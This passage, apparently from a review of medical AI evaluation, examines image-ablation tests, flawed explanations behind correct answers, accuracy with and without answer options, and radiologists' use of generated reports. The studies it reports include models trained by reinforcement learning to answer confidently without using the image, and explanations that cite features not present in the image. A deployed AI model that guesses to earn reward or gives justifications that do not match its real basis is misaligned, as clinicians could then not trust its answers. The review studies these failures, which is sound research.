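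The same study shows why a test that only removes the image can be misleading. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat, MedGemma 1.5 and the other two vision-language models that used the image answered "no" whenever they answered, so many of their answers still counted as correct for findings absent from the original X-rays. The test shows a model's default answer, but not how the model reached its answer for a real X-ray.

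### Right answers with wrong explanations

If a model can choose the right option without relying on the image, its explanation may be wrong even when its answer is right. An early study, *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), measured how often GPT-4V gave a wrong explanation for a right answer. The study used 207 questions from the NEJM Image Challenge, a public quiz, and prompted the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason its way to an answer.

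GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians who could not look anything up and 95.2% for physicians who could. But when physicians checked its explanations, they found a flaw in 35.5% of those that led to a correct answer, or about 60 of 169. The image description was flawed most often, in 27.2% of the correct answers, followed by the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

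Some of the flaws were minor, as in one case where GPT-4V said there were three CT images when there were two. Only one physician judged each question in the main analysis. When a second physician reviewed the 34 internal medicine cases, the two agreed moderately on the image descriptions (kappa 0.47). The physicians did not write explanations for others to check, so the study can't show whether their correct answers were based on better descriptions. GPT-4V is now obsolete, and its 35.5% figure should not be applied to current models.

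Gu, Fu and colleagues found the same kinds of error in newer models, including correct answers justified by features that weren't in the image. They give examples but no error rate, so their audit can't show whether these errors have become less common. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually lowered accuracy on the two benchmarks they tried. When a model misread the image, its later reasoning often reinforced the mistake.

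InternVL3, as described earlier, got credit for a BI-RADS category that its own description contradicted. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) reports that models more often chose a wrong category and repeated it in their explanation. On 5,106 BI-RADS questions, this happened in 56% of MedGemma 4B's responses and in 83% to 92% of those from the three other models.

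Explanations were also no more accurate than answers overall. MedGemma's answer was right in 42.4% of cases and its explanation in 35.8%. These percentages imply that about 8% of its responses, or about a fifth of its correct answers, paired the right category with an explanation that pointed to a different one. For every model, the explanation was right and the answer wrong in less than 5% of responses. A doctor who read the explanations would therefore rarely find a correct diagnosis that the answer had missed.

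These counts are approximate because a program extracted the category from each explanation, and it agreed with a human reader on 81% of 120 examples. The program can also miss contradictions. For example, InternVL3's explanation described a normal breast but named category 0, so the program counted it as agreeing with the answer.

Always choosing the most common category would have scored 59.4% on these questions, and none of the four models did better. The results therefore describe explanations from weak classifiers and might not apply to a model that reads mammograms well.

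When the researchers removed the mammogram or replaced it with a blank image or an unrelated photograph, MedGemma never chose "None of the above" on the BI-RADS questions, and its stated confidence stayed around 95 out of 100. InternVL3 chose "None of the above" 91% of the time, up from 14% with real mammograms. Qwen2-VL chose it 92% of the time, but it also did so for 63% of the real mammograms.

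### Stable answers

Testers sometimes reword a question to see whether a model gives the same answer, but a model that always says "yes" passes this test. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, therefore checked whether a model's answer changed when they reworded the question and when they removed the image. They tested MedGemma 4B and LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, before and after extra training to make the answers more consistent.

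The percentages below are calculated from their published counts. The questions came from MIMIC-CXR and from PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR: changed by rewording | MIMIC-CXR: changed without image | PadChest: changed by rewording | PadChest: changed without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 43% | 45% | 82% | 57% |
| MedGemma 4B, consistency training | 4% | 19% | 24% | 21% |
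| LLaVA-Rad | 31% | 21% | 2% | 1% |
| LLaVA-Rad, consistency training | 22% | 32% | 25% | 35% |

LLaVA-Rad was the most stable model on PadChest, and it gave the same answer without the X-ray about 99% of the time. Its accuracy was 82.6%, only slightly above the 81% it would have scored by always answering "yes". Its answers also tended to be confident, so a hospital that screened out uncertain answers would have kept them.

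Sadanandan and Behzadan call an answer "dangerous" if neither rewording the question nor removing the image changes it. They report a correlation of −0.89 between the share of unstable answers and the share of dangerous ones. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, since only stable answers can count as dangerous. The last two columns for each dataset avoid this problem, and they show that consistency training made MedGemma's answers much more stable but also much less dependent on the image. This trade-off is not inevitable, since the same kind of training made LLaVA-Rad's answers on MIMIC-CXR both more stable and more dependent on the image.

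"Dangerous" is also too strong a word for any single answer, because a model may have used the image even if its answer stays the same without it. For example, a model that reads every X-ray perfectly, but answers "yes" when it has no image, would keep 81% of its PadChest answers after the image was removed.

### Rewarding right answers

Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each answer that matches the answer key. This reward encourages guessing over abstaining, and it is the same whether the model found the answer in the image or in the wording of the question. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, with a version trained this way on medical questions with images. They tested both on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks.

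After training, the model's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the share of answers that changed when the researchers altered the image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. The pattern was clearest on PMC-VQA, a set of questions about figures in medical articles that also supplied the training questions. Accuracy there rose by 7 points with the original images and by 19 points, from 25% to 44%, with the altered ones. Most of the model's gain on this benchmark apparently did not depend on the image.

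The trained model also described visual details in 70% of its responses. In 61% of those responses, its answer stayed the same after the image changed, compared with 54.5% for the original model. Two images can have the same correct answer, especially for a yes/no question, so Zafar, Murali and Vashist go too far in calling such reasoning hallucinated.

A July follow-up by an overlapping team, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), makes the evidence look less certain. It reports that the 2.3-point rise in accuracy was not statistically significant. The two papers also give the same accuracies for the altered images but describe the images differently. *Beyond Accuracy* describes them as other images from the same benchmark, while the follow-up describes them as the original images cut into small squares and rearranged. A rearranged image keeps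 its colors and textures, so it could still help a model answer some questions.

In the follow-up, accuracy with no image rose from 34.5% to 54.8% after the training, almost as high as the 58.8% with images. With a blank gray image, accuracy rose only from 43.5% to 46.3%. The original model may have declined to answer more often when it received no image, and the training may have taught it to answer anyway.

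The follow-up team also trained a model with an extra reward for changing its answer when they replaced the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. This raised accuracy to 63.3%, a significant improvement over the original model, although some of the training and test data overlapped. But when the team altered the images as before, the new model changed only 30% of its answers, even fewer than the model rewarded for accuracy alone.

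## Do exam scores predict good written answers when there is no image?

Language models get far fewer medical exam questions right when they have to write the answer instead of choosing it from a list. This happens even when the questions contain no images, so poor vision can't be the only reason vision-language models score lower on open questions than on closed ones. However, the models with the best multiple-choice scores usually write the best answers too.

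### The same questions without the options

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models the same 2,576 exam questions with four answer options and then without them. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a set of practice questions for the US licensing exam. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each written answer matched the answer key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them.

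The last two columns of the table show the average tokens per question, prompt and output combined. They are calculated from the paper's totals, and the figures with options also cover 500 questions from PubMedQA.

| Model | With options | Without options | Drop in points | Tokens with options | Tokens without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 1,620 | 490 |
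| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 2,620 | 1,950 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 | 1,890 | 990 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 58.9% | 29.7 | 1,950 | 1,270 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 1,620 | 180 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 | 1,680 | 400 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31.2 | 1,820 | 570 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 5,730 | 530 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 1,810 | 210 |
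| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 | 1,890 | 900 |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 31.3 | 1,870 | 420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 1,690 | 390 |

Lucky guesses explain a small part of the drop. If a model answers a share K of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random among four options on the rest, its accuracy is K + (1 − K)/4. At 82.3% accuracy, K is about 76%, so guessing accounts for six of the 31 points. If the model could always rule out two wrong options before guessing, K would be only 65%, and guessing would account for about 18 points.

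Some questions are also unfair without their options. One MedMCQA question is "Which of the following is a tool used in gene editing?", and the key is CRISPR. A model that named TALENs, another gene-editing tool, would be right but would probably get no credit. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all such questions. The judge seems reliable at comparing an answer with the key, since a veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its decisions agreed with 49 and called the other borderline. But it can still reject a correct answer when the key is only one of several.

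Two older tests of ChatGPT found smaller drops. *ChatGPT's performance in German OB/GYN exams* (2023) reports 39 correct answers out of 46 with answer options and 33 out of 41 without them, a drop of about four percentage points. The researchers left out five questions that asked which answer was incorrect, since nobody can answer those without the options. The sample is too small to rule out a larger drop.

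ChatGPT's accuracy on 191 UK licensing questions fell from 88% to 68% when the answer options were removed, according to the counts in *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)* (2025). The size of the drop depended on the type of question. Without options, ChatGPT got 84% of the diagnosis questions right, down from 91%, but only 51% of the questions about managing a patient's care. On the management questions, 33% of its answers were indeterminate and 16% were wrong, so most of the lost marks came from indeterminate answers.

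Both language models and people do worse on medical questions when they have to write the answer instead of choosing from options. Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *It is Too Many Options*, built FreeMedQA, a set of medical questions with multiple-choice and free-response versions, and used a language model to grade the free responses. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored 39.4 points lower on average on the free-response versions, and human test-takers scored 22.3 points lower. More than half of the models' drop may therefore come from free response being harder for everyone.

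### Do medical models depend more on the options?

The two MedGemma models had the largest drops in the table. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models trained on medical data rely more on the options than general models do.

The three largest drops may reflect less reasoning as well as the change of format. The models with these drops, the two MedGemmas and Qwen 3.5 9B, also had the largest falls in token use when the options were removed, by a factor of 9 to 11, compared with 1.3 to 4.4 for the other nine models. Without options, MedGemma 27B used about 180 tokens per question, including the question itself, which averages 82 words, so it can't have written much more than the answer. Longer prompts may explain part of the higher counts with options, but these three models probably also did much less written reasoning when the options were missing. On MedBullets alone, MedGemma 4B lost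 28.4 points, exactly the average.

### What the options give away

Answer options can help a model even when the question is hidden. Singh and colleagues gradually hid the question text while leaving the options visible. With the questions fully hidden, the three models still scored 6.7% above chance on average, and GPT-4o chose the right option 37.3% of the time. The models' free-response scores under the same condition were close to zero.

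Memorization of the test is unlikely to explain most of the models' scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal had models reconstruct the hidden question from its four options, and Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded for 26.8% of the questions. A successful reconstruction could mean that the model had memorized the question, but two AI raters examined 120 of them from all the models and judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. The raters found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. The models also averaged 81.0% on the multiple-choice questions they could not reconstruct.

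Models can even do well on questions about an organ that does not exist. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge* (2025) used language models to write textbooks and exam questions about an invented organ, the "Glianorex". Other models, which had not seen the textbooks, answered 64% of the questions correctly, compared with 27% for physicians. Because language models wrote the questions, the correct options may have had a style that other language models could recognize, so the result probably overstates how much models would gain from such cues in a real exam. It still shows that a model can score well above physicians without any relevant medical knowledge.

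### Does the ranking survive?

Exam scores predict how the models rank on written answers much better than they predict how many of those answers will be right. Across the twelve models in the table, the rank correlation between accuracy with and without answer options is 0.91. The top four models are the same in both formats.

The ranking is less dependable for models with similar scores. MedGemma 27B was nine points ahead of GPT-OSS 20B with answer options but slightly behind it without them. The gap between small and large models was also narrower on multiple choice. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers, and the larger models' average lead was 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without. Part of this difference may arise because scores cannot exceed 100%, which leaves the best models little room to pull ahead on multiple choice.

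MediQAl, the set of French exam questions, gives similar results. The table shows eight of the models that Bazoge tested. The judge's scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, and ROUGE-1 measures the overlap of single words with the expert's answer. The last row is a baseline that only repeats the first words of the question.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open answers, LLM judge | Open answers, ROUGE-1 | Open answers, BERTScore |
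|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.2 | 82.2 | 16.3 | 76.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.0 | 74.3 | 16.7 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 15.3 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 68.8 | 15.2 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 47.3 | 65.7 | 13.3 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.9 | 59.5 | 13.8 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4 | 47.3 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 23.5 | 39.6 | 8.1 | 64.7 |
| First words of the question | – | 10.1 | 7.9 | 72.6 |

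Across the 14 models with both scores, the rank correlation between multiple-choice accuracy and the judge's score is 0.88. The main exception among the stronger models is DeepSeek-V3, which falls from third place to sixth.

Most models in the table score higher on open answers than on multiple choice, but this doesn't mean that the open questions were easier. The two formats used different questions, and the judge gave partial credit. Bazoge also removed every multiple-choice question that at least one of three small models could answer, but did not filter the open questions this way.

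The difficulty of a closed test also depends on its rules. Another part of MediQAl has questions with several right options, and a model gets credit only if it selects exactly the right set. GPT-4o did so on 43.7% of these questions, compared with 61.0% on questions with one right option. *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education* (2026), a review of studies on ear, nose and throat medicine, also describes evaluations in which models did worse on multiple-choice questions than on single-choice or open-ended ones.

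The word-based scores and the judge's scores rank some of the open answers differently. DeepSeek-R1 has a slightly higher ROUGE-1 than o3, but the judge scores o3 eight points higher. Repeating the question gets a higher BERTScore than the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, but the judge gives the repetition 10 points and the model 66. The judge's scores are more accurate here, since repeating the question does not answer it.

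Some errors in the open format had little to do with medicine. Bazoge noticed that the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often turned an open question into a multiple-choice one by inventing options. They sometimes gave only a letter as the final answer, which was useless without the invented list.

### Exams and clinical tasks in 39 benchmarks

More widely cited evidence compares exam benchmarks with benchmarks meant to resemble clinical work. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 benchmarks and classed 21 as knowledge-based, 15 as practice-based and three as hybrids. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam, but 45% to 69% on practice benchmarks. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness".

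That may be right, but these ranges can't show how much accuracy a model loses when it moves from exams to practice, because the tasks, models and metrics all differ. The practice range rests mainly on three results:

- **DiagnosisArena (45.8%)** uses cases from leading medical journals, which tend to publish unusual or difficult ones.
- **MedAgentBench (69.7%)** measures how often a model completes a task in a simulated system of patient records.
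- **HealthBench (60%)** contains 5,000 conversations about health, and physicians wrote the criteria for scoring each one. A model that earns 60% of the points may have left out useful advice without stating anything false.

The sorting of the benchmarks is also questionable. Gong and colleagues class a Swedish licensing exam as practice and a Korean one as knowledge. They also class MedBullets as practice, although it consists of exam-style questions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 89.1% on MedBullets with answer options and 67.3% without them, so changing the format alone can move a score from the review's knowledge range to its practice range. The review also reports maximum scores of 0.91 for safety and 0.86 for effectiveness on CSEDB, another practice benchmark, which are far above its range for practice.

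The review also cites a closer comparison: diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written case descriptions to 62.7% when the information came from a conversation with a patient over several turns. This drop reflects the difficulty of obtaining and combining information, which exam questions with one-line answers do not test, whether or not they are multiple choice.

### Written advice for Kenyan nurses

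A model can score low on open exam questions and still write advice that is no worse than a doctor's. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) collected case descriptions from Kenyan nurses and compared written advice from five models and local clinicians on 507 of them. The models were GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, all accessed in mid-2025. Six experienced family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote them. Higher ratings are better in every row, including those on harm and omissions.

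| Domain | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Accuracy and expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Logical structure | 2.96 | 4.30–4.73 |
| Understanding the question | 2.99 | 4.32–4.74 |
| Few critical omissions | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Clear communication | 3.95 | 4.65–4.80 |
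| Fit with local conditions | 4.33 | up to 4.86 |
| Little unnecessary content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| No demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

The clinicians nearly matched the models only on demographic bias and unnecessary content. Unwanted content was also the weak point of the Med-PaLM models when physicians rated their answers in 2023.

The comparison favored the models in several ways. The clinicians wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse who already knew the basics, and their median answer was 100 words long. The models were told to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and to use local guidelines, and their median answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. Longer answers can cover more of what a rater might look for, and their length and style may also have revealed that a model wrote them. More than half of the clinicians had less than a year of experience. In the clinicians'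 favor, Mwaniki and colleagues had removed 231 poor or incomplete responses from the larger pool of clinicians' answers.

The raters often disagreed. Depending on the domain, their weighted kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the clinicians' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. Kappa can be low when nearly all ratings are high, as they were for the models, so the low values don't undermine the large differences between models and clinicians, but they make the small differences among the models hard to interpret.

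MedGemma's ratings were close to those of the other models, although the MedGemma models did poorly on exam questions without answer options. This may be because an exam question has only one accepted answer, whereas a nurse can use advice that lists several possible diagnoses and the next steps. The raters did not count fabrications separately, so a highly rated answer could still contain false statements.

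### Are newer models closing the gap?

The best recent models' scores seem to drop less when they have to write the answer instead of choosing from options. The three models in FreeMedQA, all released by 2024, lost 39 points on average, while GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, lost 24 in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the gap. But within Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, Luna's score without options was 73% of its score with them, compared with 48% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from 2024.

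The test did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models, and HealthBench's 60% score dates from 2025, so neither result shows how well the strongest current models write. Luna still missed about a third of the questions without answer options. Some of those questions have several right answers but the answer key accepts only one, so even a model with complete medical knowledge would not score 100%.

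## How do generated reports fare with radiologists?

Radiologists who check chest X-ray reports without knowing who or what wrote them tend to find more serious errors in generated reports than in their colleagues' reports. The difference is small for the strongest specialist models, partly because radiologists' reports also contain errors.

*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested MAIRA-X, a successor to MAIRA-2 that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic trained on more than two million of the clinic's X-ray studies. Nine radiologists took part, and three of them reviewed the generated and the original report for each of 561 studies. They found critical errors, meaning those that could affect the patient's care, in 4.6% of the generated reports and 3.0% of the originals. They would have left 79.3% of the generated reports and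 84.6% of the originals unchanged.

Most of the difference came from omissions. At least one sentence was missing from 12.7% of the generated reports and 8.0% of the originals, while 12.3% and 11.0% contained a wrong sentence. The paper's abstract emphasizes that 97.4% of the generated sentences and 97.7% of the original sentences were acceptable, but these figures don't count omissions. MAIRA-X was also poor at detecting misplaced tubes and catheters, and Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to check every reported placement against the image.

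The reviewers often disagreed, and for more than 80% of the errors and omissions, only one of the three had noticed the problem. The three most senior radiologists therefore re-examined every case with a reported critical error and decided by majority. The critical error rates fell to 3.1% for generated reports and 1.2% for originals, so the rate for generated reports was now 2.6 times the rate for originals, up from 1.5 times. Disputed errors had raised both rates by similar amounts, which had lowered the ratio.

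Weaker models do much worse. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five radiologists rated reports on 300 X-rays on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, averaged 1.70, and the team's own specialist model, Janus-Pro-CXR, 3.22. At least three of the five radiologists preferred the specialist model's report to the published one in only 15.3% of cases.

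*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) gives examples of errors in reports on emergency X-rays. Lingshu's report omitted a large pneumothorax that the other four models' reports described correctly. MedGemma's report included the pneumothorax but described lung tissue obviously compressed by the trapped air as a mass or tumor, infection, fluid or consolidation. This list would only have confused a doctor, although listing alternatives can express useful doubt in other cases.

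### How often are radiologists' own reports wrong?

Google's Flamingo-CXR, first described in 2023, was an early model to be compared in detail with radiologists. The final paper, *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), compares its reports with radiologists' reports on X-rays of hospital inpatients and outpatients. Both reports contained a clinically significant error in 24.8% of cases, only the generated report did in 22.8%, and only the radiologist's did in 14.0%. In total, 47.6% of the generated reports and 38.8% of the radiologists' reports contained such an error.

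The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes another large comparison on chest X-rays. Raters accepted 70.5% of generated reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The next table compares the error rates in the three studies.

| Study and type of error | Generated reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
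| MAIRA-X, critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| MAIRA-X, critical error confirmed by senior radiologists | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Flamingo-CXR, clinically significant error | 47.6% | 38.8% |
| Study in the systematic review, false finding | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| Study in the systematic review, missed finding | 18.5% | 17.8% |

The radiologists did better in every row, but by no more than nine percentage points. The rows can't be compared because the studies defined and counted errors differently. The review's figures are also slightly uncertain, since the count beside the 11.3% does not match that percentage.

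The Flamingo-CXR error rates look alarming for both the generated reports and the radiologists' own. They are much higher than those in the preprint, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), where two radiologists checked each report. If more people checked each report for the final version, there were more chances for someone to object. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the radiologists who wrote the original reports. They had often seen earlier scans and other views, while the raters in the preprint saw a single frontal X-ray, so a correct remark about a change since the last scan could count as an error.

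The model and the radiologists often made different mistakes. In 36.8% of the inpatient and outpatient cases, only one of the two reports had a significant error, so a radiologist with a draft might catch errors that either would make alone. In the preprint's simple test of this idea, radiologists corrected the drafts they disagreed with, and two others compared each corrected draft with the radiologist's original report. At least one of the two considered the corrected draft as good or better in 80% of the Indian cases, up from 63% before correction, and in 66% of the US cases, up from 54%.

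Requiring approval from at least one of two raters is a lenient standard. If each rater had an independent 50% chance of approving a draft, 75% of drafts would pass. Both raters preferred the original report in a third of the US cases, even after a radiologist had corrected the draft. Some of the corrections were crude, such as replacing a whole sentence with the word "Cardiomegaly".

### Normal and abnormal X-rays

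At least half the panel rated Flamingo-CXR's report as good as the radiologist's or better in 77.7% of the inpatient and outpatient cases. For patients without relevant abnormalities, the figure was 94%. An average can depend heavily on the proportion of healthy patients in the test. Suppose a model's reports are acceptable for 94% of normal X-rays and 70% of abnormal ones. Its average would be about 89% if four-fifths of the X-rays were normal, but about 75% if only one-fifth were.

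In the preprint, raters found about 1 clinically significant error per 100 generated reports on normal X-rays from India, compared with 8 per 100 original reports. On abnormal X-rays from the same hospitals, they found 9 per 100 generated reports and 11 per 100 originals. But on abnormal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, they found 29 per 100 generated reports and 10 per 100 originals.

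The same model was slightly better than radiologists in one country and made almost three times as many significant errors in another. Tanno and colleagues point out that the Boston reports are more detailed and follow templates less closely. The Boston X-rays also came from sicker patients, whom the final paper describes as intensive care cases. In 56.1% of the Boston cases, half the panel or more found the generated report at least as good as the radiologist's.

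### Drafts in live use

In hospitals, a radiologist normally edits the generated draft and signs the result. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago, from November 2023 to April 2024. The team's model wrote a draft within seconds of an X-ray, and participating radiologists could open it as a template in their usual software. The team compared 11,980 reports started from a draft with 11,980 earlier reports by the same radiologists.

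Average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds when radiologists used the generated drafts. The 29.4-second reduction has a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so it could be as small as 8 seconds or as large as 51. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no such change over the same period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation.

Other radiologists then rated 800 of the final reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and their ratings showed no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added a correction to about 0.14% of the reports with drafts (17) and 0.13% of those without (16). These corrections are a weak measure of safety because someone has to notice the error first. Blinded reviewers in other studies found significant errors in far more than 0.14% of reports, so most errors probably never lead to a correction.

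The results also do not show that the drafts were accurate. Radiologists made a median of 31 word changes per 100 generated words in chest X-ray drafts, and 63 in drafts for other body parts. Some of these edits were surely stylistic, but the quality that the raters approved came from both the model and the radiologist. The study was not randomized, and radiologists may have chosen the draft more often when it looked good. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (2025) describes a follow-up at Northwestern that covered 52,230 CT studies.

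Bai and colleagues randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without drafts from Janus-Pro-CXR, and one radiologist from each group reported on each of 296 patients. A senior radiologist reviewed the reports before the hospital released a final version. With drafts, the juniors' reports scored 4.36 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.12 without, and took 18% less time. Five experts had to choose between the two reports on each patient, and the majority preferred the assisted one in 54.3% of cases.

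The improvement in quality was therefore modest. It is also less certain than the very small p-values suggest, because the analysis treated the 296 patients as the sample, but the trial randomized only 20 radiologists. A few unusually careful or fast radiologists in one group could have affected the result.

The table compares time savings in five studies. AIRead is a model from the South Korean company Soombit.ai. Its figures come from AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* and the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, which notes that the study's corresponding author worked for the developer. The last row gives the developers' own figures from *NV-Reason-CT* (2026).

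| Study | Images | Without draft | With draft | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern, live use | 23,960 X-rays | 189.2 s | 159.8 s | 16% |
| Janus-Pro-CXR, randomized trial | 296 chest X-rays | 147.6 s | 120.6 s | 18% |
| AIRead, five readers | 758 chest X-rays | 34.2 s | 19.8 s | 42% |
| Simulated drafts, three readers | 20 chest CTs | 573 s | 435 s | 24% |
| NV-Reason-CT | CT scans | 26.3 min | 13.1 min | 50% |

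The two studies in clinical care found the smallest reductions. All five teams tested their own system or had another tie to a company in this field. The readers reported the NV-Reason-CT times themselves, and its developers say that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

Time savings may also depend on whether an X-ray is normal. The same review describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which radiologists used AI that did not write reports. Reading time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when the AI found nothing, but stayed at about 18.5 seconds when it found something. AI-drafted reports seem to save time on abnormal X-rays too. In the Janus-Pro-CXR trial, the time for X-rays with three or more findings fell 16%, from 197.6 to 165.1 seconds. Huang and colleagues also report savings across a wide range of abnormalities.

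### What a reviewing radiologist may miss

A radiologist editing a draft can check a fabricated finding against the image and delete it. An omission is harder to catch because the draft doesn't indicate where to look. This matters for models such as MAIRA-X and the CT models that left most findings out of their reports.

Radiologists miss some errors in reports even when they are looking for them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions in 200 reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while less senior attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%.

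Wrong advice can also change how a radiologist reads an image. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists categorized correctly.

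| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice. Experience reduced it, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the machine's suggestion was wrong.

Missed findings had a similar effect in a more recent mammography study. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test set of 60 mammograms, with 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 false alarms. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, apparently about the same study, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so the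 AI's advice seems to have affected where they searched as well as how they judged what they saw.

Both experiments used short suggestions rather than written reports. A fluent draft might influence readers more, because confident prose can suggest more certainty than the model's output warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. A draft could also influence readers less, since editing forces them to consider each sentence.

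The most direct test of drafts with known errors, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), used only 20 chest CTs and three readers. GPT-4 turned the original reports into simulated drafts and added one to three errors to half of them. The readers edited either a draft or a standard "normal" template. Their final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 with the template, a difference that was not statistically significant.

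The experiment used only 59 reports, too few to rule out a substantial anchoring effect from the planted errors. The comparison also favored the drafts, because the correct drafts contained findings from the original radiologist and the template contained none. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, which would help a reader check a fabricated finding but not notice a missing one. Four of the researchers, including the senior author, had ties to the company a2z Radiology AI.

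The Janus-Pro-CXR trial may show anchoring in clinical care. Junior radiologists given drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, compared with 36.1% for those without drafts. Both groups read the same X-rays, so either the unaided group missed many cases or the drafts led the other group to diagnose too many. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts made the juniors more confident, so that "possible bilateral bronchitis" became "bilateral bronchitis". Without an independent diagnosis for each patient, the trial can't show whether this confidence was justified or whether the drafts removed a doubt that the next doctor needed to know about.

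In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists saw diagnoses that DeepSeek-R1 had suggested from the written findings of 500 brain MRI scans. The suggestions led them to change their diagnosis in 128 cases, correctly in 104 (about 21% of all patients) and wrongly in 24 (about 5%).

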